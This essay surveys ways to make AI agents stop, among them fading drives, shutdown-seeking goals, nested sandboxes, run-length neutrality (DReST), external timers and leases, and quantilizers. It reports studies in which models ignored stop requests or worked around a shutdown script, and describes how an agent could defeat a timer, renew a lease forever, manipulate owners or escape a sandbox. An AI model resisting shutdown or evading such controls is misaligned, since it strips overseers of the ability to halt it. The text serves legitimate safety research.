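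Asking for approval only every nine hours is at least a light burden. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so many of them are still paying attention. How much a renewal protects them depends on what they notice. If an owner has a 50% chance of spotting a bad goal at each renewal, the agent will pursue it for about 19 hours of work on average. If the chance is 10%, the average is 93 hours.

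## Other ways to make an AI stop

A timer that cuts the power would make an agent pause every nine hours without a fading drive. Designers could instead give the agent the goal of being shut down, make it neutral about how long it runs, or limit how hard it searches for the best action. All of these could restrain an agent with a bad goal, but only the timer leaves the agent unchanged.

### Shutdown as a goal

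Adding a constant to all of an agent's rewards normally doesn't change its choices, but *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* describes an exception, because death doesn't get the constant. The paper's idealised agent maximises its expected total reward and dies when it stops receiving observations. It gets no reward after that, so death is always worth zero. If rewards range from 0 to 1, staying alive is no worse than death, and the agent avoids any action that leads to certain death. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, the range becomes −1 to 0. Staying alive is then no better than death, so the agent takes such an action as soon as it can.

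Suppose the paperclip maker gets a reward of 0.6 a day for the next ten days. Staying on is worth 6 and shutting down is worth 0, so it stays on. Subtracting 1 from each day's reward leaves −0.4 a day, which makes staying on worth −4, so it shuts itself down.

A fading drive can also give an agent a reason to get itself switched off. In the hourly example, the agent rests after 9.3 hours because resting is worth zero and another hour of work would be worth less. If each idle hour also carried a tiny penalty, the agent would prefer being switched off to resting.

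An agent that wants to shut down from the start is fairly safe but not very useful, according to *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024), because it will shut down instead of working. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) try to solve this by making shutdown hard to reach and granting it as a reward. They would lock the off switch in a safe and open the safe once the agent had done enough work. If they were worried about hacking, they would protect the safe with cryptographic codes, so that an agent that learned to hack would use that ability to switch itself off.

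Suppose shutdown is worth 100 points to the paperclip maker, each hour of effort subtracts 2 points, and the owners open the safe after ten hours of work, so working is worth 80 points. The agent could first spend an hour on the lock, which would subtract 2 points but save it 20 if it succeeded. That is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 10%, so a weak agent will do the work, but one strong enough to open the lock will shut itself down instead.

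Shutdown also avoids the endless checking of Bostrom's agent with 32 paperclips, because an agent can't keep checking that it is off once it has shut down. Goldstein and Robinson add that an agent can't wrongly believe it has shut down, because it has to exist to believe anything. Temporary shutdown works less well, because an agent that expects to wake up might first set up defences against anyone who would disable it for good, especially if it also wants to make paperclips.

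They think developers could train an agent to seek shutdown by giving it a large reward whenever it presses an off switch. But the agent might learn to value pressing the switch rather than being shut down, and then it would do best to disconnect the switch and keep pressing it. It might also count every copy of itself as part of itself, and do great damage to make sure none was left running.

A well-known objection is that such an agent will manipulate people into switching it off. If the paperclip maker could get its owners to switch it off within an hour by producing disturbing images, misbehaving would be worth 98 points, compared with 80 for working. Goldstein and Robinson suggest a slow shutdown instead, in which the owners cut the agent's computing power until it can barely act, but leave it on. If the agent spent 30 hours in that state and counted each hour as a loss of 2 points,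 misbehaving would be worth only 38. However, it would be odd for the owners to keep a misbehaving agent running in an emergency, even at a very low level.

### Making dangerous ability trigger shutdown

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) describes an agent whose primary goal is to shut itself down and which pursues its owners' task only if it can't. He would put the agent inside two nested sandboxes, which are enclosures that limit what a program can reach, with the off switch between them. The inner sandbox is just strong enough that breaking out of it would be a worrying sign, and the outer one is as strong as possible.

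Every dangerous ability should provide a quick way out of the inner sandbox. For example, the owners could set up a public website that shuts the agent down on the first visit, and tell the agent about it. An agent that gained unrestricted access to the web, even by persuading a person to visit the site for it, would use that access to shut itself down.

Conitzer's agent would, in theory, stop as soon as it became dangerous, but an agent with a fading drive works for the same length of time however capable it is. With a four-hour half-life, the paperclip maker works for 9.3 hours, and a very capable agent could do great harm in that time.

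Conitzer raises many objections to his own proposal. The agent might shut itself down by blowing up the world. It might first start other powerful AI systems to make sure it stayed off, or spend a long time preparing conditions for its plan. Conitzer would tell it to leave quickly and gracefully, but admits that this is hard to specify. A language model previously trained or instructed to complete every objective it receives might also put off its shutdown until it had done the secondary task as well as possible.

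People may not heed the warning either. When an agent shuts itself down, its owners can strengthen the inner sandbox and restart it, and competition could push them to do so repeatedly. Owners can also keep restarting an agent whose drive has faded, but in Conitzer's design each restart with a stronger sandbox delays the next warning. Eventually the agent may have a dangerous ability that no longer lets it escape the inner sandbox and so doesn't trigger the warning.

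The inner sandbox might also hold for years while people come to depend on the agent, until one day the agent finds a way out and stops. Going back to an older version may not help if the agent got out using a widely reported discovery, since the older version might use it too. Conitzer would therefore prefer puzzles that an agent solves either immediately or never. A fading drive carries less of this risk, because an agent that stops every nine hours forces its owners to plan for interruptions.

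The agent might also spend its time trying to escape instead of working. Conitzer thinks designers can set things up so that it soon gives up. In the example with the safe, it would give up once its chance of opening the lock in the next hour fell below 10%.

Conitzer also works out what would have to be true for the scheme to keep people safe. He describes an agent by a list of abilities, but a single scale can illustrate the argument. Suppose an agent can leave the inner sandbox at level 5 and becomes dangerous at level 8. Developers must test an agent between those levels before they try a stronger one. That agent must immediately leave the sandbox and press the button, and the developers must then stop building stronger agents. If all this holds for every dangerous ability, nobody builds a dangerous agent. Conitzer calls these assumptions rather strong. For example, the scheme fails if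 abilities jump from level 4 to level 9 in one generation.

### Neutrality about run length

Some designers want an agent that has no preference about being shut down, because one that wants to be off may misbehave and one that wants to stay on may resist. An older method, utility indifference, adds a correction to the utility function so that shutdown is always worth exactly as much as continuing. If a paperclip maker with a constant drive expects 192 points from the next 24 hours, it gets 192 points for being shut down now. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, object that this agent would act as if shutdown were impossible, so it would have no reason to keep its off switch working.

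One proposal is to build an agent that has preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is the whole sequence of situations and actions in a run. The agent prefers some four-hour runs to others, but has no preference between a four-hour run and an eight-hour one. Preference here is defined by behaviour, so an agent prefers one option if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

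Lacking a preference in this sense is different from valuing two options equally. An agent that valued 400 clips in four hours exactly as much as 800 clips in eight would choose the longer run if it offered one extra clip. The agent that Thornley and colleagues want would still choose at random, so no single numerical ranking of outcomes can describe its choices. The theorems about shutdown assume that an agent can rank every pair of outcomes, so they don't apply to this agent.

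Suppose the paperclip maker produces 100 clips an hour, and its owners are equally likely to switch it off after four hours or after eight. It can raise the chance of an eight-hour run to 90% by spending six minutes locking the door. An ordinary maximiser locks the door because that raises its expected output from 600 clips to 750. The neutral agent compares only runs of equal length. Locking the door would cut its output from 400 clips to 390 in a four-hour run and from 800 to 790 in an eight-hour run, so it leaves the door unlocked.

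This argument works only if resisting shutdown leaves the agent worse off at some length and better off at none. If the agent could move to a faster computer that its owners can't switch off, it would make more clips at every length, so it would move. Thornley and colleagues rule this out by assuming there is always a way of allowing shutdown that is at least as good at every length. Here that would mean an equally fast computer that the owners can switch off, which may not exist in practice.

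To train neutral agents, they use a reward scheme called DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. An agent moves around a small grid collecting coins. In the main example its run ends after four steps, unless it steps on a button that adds four more. The agent plays the same grid 64 times in a series, and the reward for a coin is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where c is the value of the coin, m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of the length it chose, i is the position of the run in the series, N is the number of earlier runs of the same length, and k is the number of possible lengths. The constant λ is 0.9.

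Suppose the agent has chosen the long run three times. In the fourth run, choosing the long run again gives an exponent of 1.5, which multiplies its reward by 0.85, and choosing the short one gives an exponent of −1.5, which multiplies its reward by 1.17. The agent can't tell which run it is in, so it can't alternate. Thornley and colleagues prove that its best policy is to choose each length equally often at random, and then to collect as much as it can in the time it has.

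Ten agents were trained with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward, for 131,072 runs each. Neutrality is 0 for an agent that always chooses the same run length and 1 for an even split. The ordinary agents averaged 0.199, which means choosing the long run about 97% of the time. The DReST agents averaged 0.9945, or roughly a 54 to 46 split. Usefulness is the share an agent collects of what is available in a run of its chosen length. It was 0.936 for the ordinary agents and 0.900 for the DReST agents.

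The scheme also tolerated some error in m. In another grid, Thornley and colleagues left out the division by m and varied the value of one coin. Neutrality stayed above 0.5, which corresponds to a split of about 89 to 11, even when that coin was worth ten times or one tenth as much as the other.

The usefulness score understates the loss because it doesn't count the coins an agent misses by choosing a short run. In the main example, the best available coin is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. Even a perfectly neutral agent would average 2.5, a sixth less than an agent that always presses the button.

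In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that this loss can be arbitrarily large. A perfectly neutral agent would skip the long run half the time even if it offered a thousand coins. He compares the agent to someone who reasons that they will be richer if they don't pay their taxes, whether or not they go to jail. That reasoning is mistaken because it ignores that paying makes jail less likely. The neutral agent likewise ignores how its actions affect how long it runs.

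This is a fair description of the agent, but ignoring that effect also keeps the agent from locking the door. The loss is small if the owners decide how long the agent runs, because they can leave it on. It is larger if the agent has to look after itself, for example by charging its battery or paying for its computing time, since it won't give up anything just to run longer. There is also little evidence outside small grids. Thorstad describes a later experiment by Carissa Cullen and colleagues in which deep-learning agents came close to the best possible scores on both measures, but those agents also moved around grids.

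Neutrality doesn't make an agent stop, so a neutral agent with a bad goal carries on until someone switches it off. But combining neutrality with a fading drive, which is untested, could remove a new agent's reason to resist shutdown. If the agent in design B applied its fading weights only when comparing runs of the same length, it would still make clips for 9.3 hours and then rest, but it would have no reason to give up anything to stay on.

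### Timers and leases

People already use timers to avoid paying for cloud computers they forgot to turn off. *systemd*, a short guide, explains how to make a machine shut down after a fixed time, with five minutes' notice so the user can cancel. *Auto Shutdown Script* describes a method closer to a lease, which ends unless renewed. Every five minutes, the machine checks whether anyone is logged in or a protected command is running, and shuts down if neither is true.

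An agent could defeat both. It could cancel the first shutdown during the five minutes if it had administrator access, and it could renew the second lease forever by starting a protected command that never ends. A timer for an AI system therefore has to be outside the agent's control, and only a person or a separate system should be able to renew it.

The computer scientist Roy Sterritt proposed a similar rule for software in general. He called it apoptotic computing, after apoptosis, the process by which cells destroy themselves. Software built this way shuts down unless it keeps receiving a signal to keep running, so a broken connection stops it. That is safer than letting an agent with a bad goal continue, but it would also stop a useful agent whenever the network failed.

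Telling the agent that its time is up may be simpler, but models don't always comply. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven current models respond to such messages. It inserted a request to stop at ten different points in recorded sessions of agents at work, and gave the model a tool for checking that the request came from its operator. Across 63,000 tests, models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, 3.6% of the time on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4% of the time in recorded conversations with software developers. The highest rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks. Some models used the tool, which confirmed that the request was genuine, and still didn't stop.

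Earlier runs without the checking tool went worse. When told that they had used 95% of their token budget and must stop, models failed to comply in 20.6% of the programming tests and 31.1% of the command-line tests. In response to one budget notice, Kimi K3 wrote that it had to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. An announced limit can therefore make an agent hurry instead of stop, much as falling weights do.

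Without the tool, outsiders could also stop some of the models. When Biyani and colleagues hid a fake stop request in files that the agents read, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases. An external timer avoids both problems because it doesn't depend on how the agent responds to a message. The tests recorded only a model's response to the request, and a model that carried on might have stopped a step later. The tests are better evidence against relying on announcements than for the claim that these models would resist being switched off.

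The tests also showed no clear sign that a model's drive to finish weakens by itself. On the programming tasks, non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the start of the sessions to 1.2% near the end, partly because more models replied that they had nearly finished. This fits the stopping rule, which keeps an agent working longer when it is close to finishing a job. On the command-line tasks, the rate was highest around the middle and lower at the end.

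Thorstad discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which the models could reach the shutdown mechanism. Thirteen models were solving maths problems when they learned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, managed to answer further problems in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% or less for the two OpenAI models, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In another team's tests, the resistance disappeared once the instructions explained how to shut down. Those models are from 2025. Thorstad is right that unclear instructions explain much of the result, but an owner who puts the timer out of the AI's reach doesn't have to find the right wording.

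If the owners always renew a lease, the agent may also underestimate the risk of refusal, because it can learn only from the days on which it is still running. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* proves that an idealised learner grows more confident that it will survive, even when the danger is real. Suppose an agent starts by giving a 50% chance that each renewal carries a 5% risk of refusal, and a 50% chance that refusal never happens. After 30 renewals, it gives the first possibility only about an 18% chance, so it has more reason to make plans that extend beyond the end of its lease.

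In 2022, D. A. Dalrymple proposed putting the time limit in the agent's utility function, so that the agent prefers to shut down after a set time. Thornley and colleagues say this would help, but doubt that any duration is both long enough for useful work and short enough to be safe. The same doubt applies to choosing a half-life for a fading drive.

### Limiting how hard the agent searches

In 2016 the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor described the quantilizer, an agent that doesn't always take the best action it can find. It starts from a baseline, such as the actions a human worker might take and how likely each one is. It ranks those actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the best tenth, for example, in proportion to their baseline probabilities. No action then becomes more than ten times as likely as in the baseline. If one baseline action in a million is catastrophic,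 at most one in 100,000 of the quantilizer's actions will be.

Small risks still add up, as they do for noisy agents, and over 10,000 actions the chance of a catastrophe could be almost 10%. A quantilizer also has no reason to stop unless the baseline includes stopping. Designers could make its drive fade by doubling the fraction every four hours, which would take it from a tenth to the whole baseline in about 13.3 hours. The agent would then behave like an ordinary worker, so it would keep making paperclips if an ordinary worker in its position would.

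### What a fading drive adds to a timer

A timer that the agent can't reach is a simpler safeguard than a fading drive. Owners can test it in a few minutes, and it works whatever goals the agent learned in training. It doesn't make the agent stop checking its work too early, though it can leave a job half done.

A fading drive is more useful when the agent might be able to tamper with the timer. Suppose a timer stops the agent in the hourly example after eight hours, although clips would keep their value until hour 24. With a constant drive, the agent loses 16 hours of work worth 8 points an hour, so it would give up as many as 128 points to disable the timer. Under design B, it would have stopped by itself 1.3 hours later and loses only about 0.3 points, so even a badly protected timer might be enough to stop it.

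The fade also makes arrangements that outlast the timer less valuable to the agent, such as ordering a factory that will keep making clips after the agent is off. But all of this helps only if training has produced a fade like design B's.

The table compares the designs by the three aims: stopping a runaway process, preventing long-range plotting and making the agent easier to interrupt.

| Design | What the agent's motives must be like | Aims it serves | How it fails |
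|---|---|---|---|
| Fading drive (design B) | The task loses value by the calendar, while effort keeps its full weight | All three, but the agent is hardest to interrupt when new | The half-life is too long for safety or too short for the job, or the agent starts helpers |
| Shutdown as a goal | It wants to be off more than it wants anything else | Stops a runaway process if the agent can reach the switch; the agent welcomes interruption | The agent misbehaves to get shut down, or owners keep strengthening the sandbox |
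| Neutrality about run length | It has no preference between runs of different lengths | Makes the agent easier to interrupt | Nobody switches it off, or resisting shutdown also helps with the task |
| Outside timer or lease | Nothing | Stops a runaway process | The agent reaches the timer or leaves something running elsewhere, or owners renew automatically |
| Quantilizer | It accepts a random choice among good actions | Makes long-range plots less likely if the baseline rarely contains them | It doesn't stop, and small risks add up |
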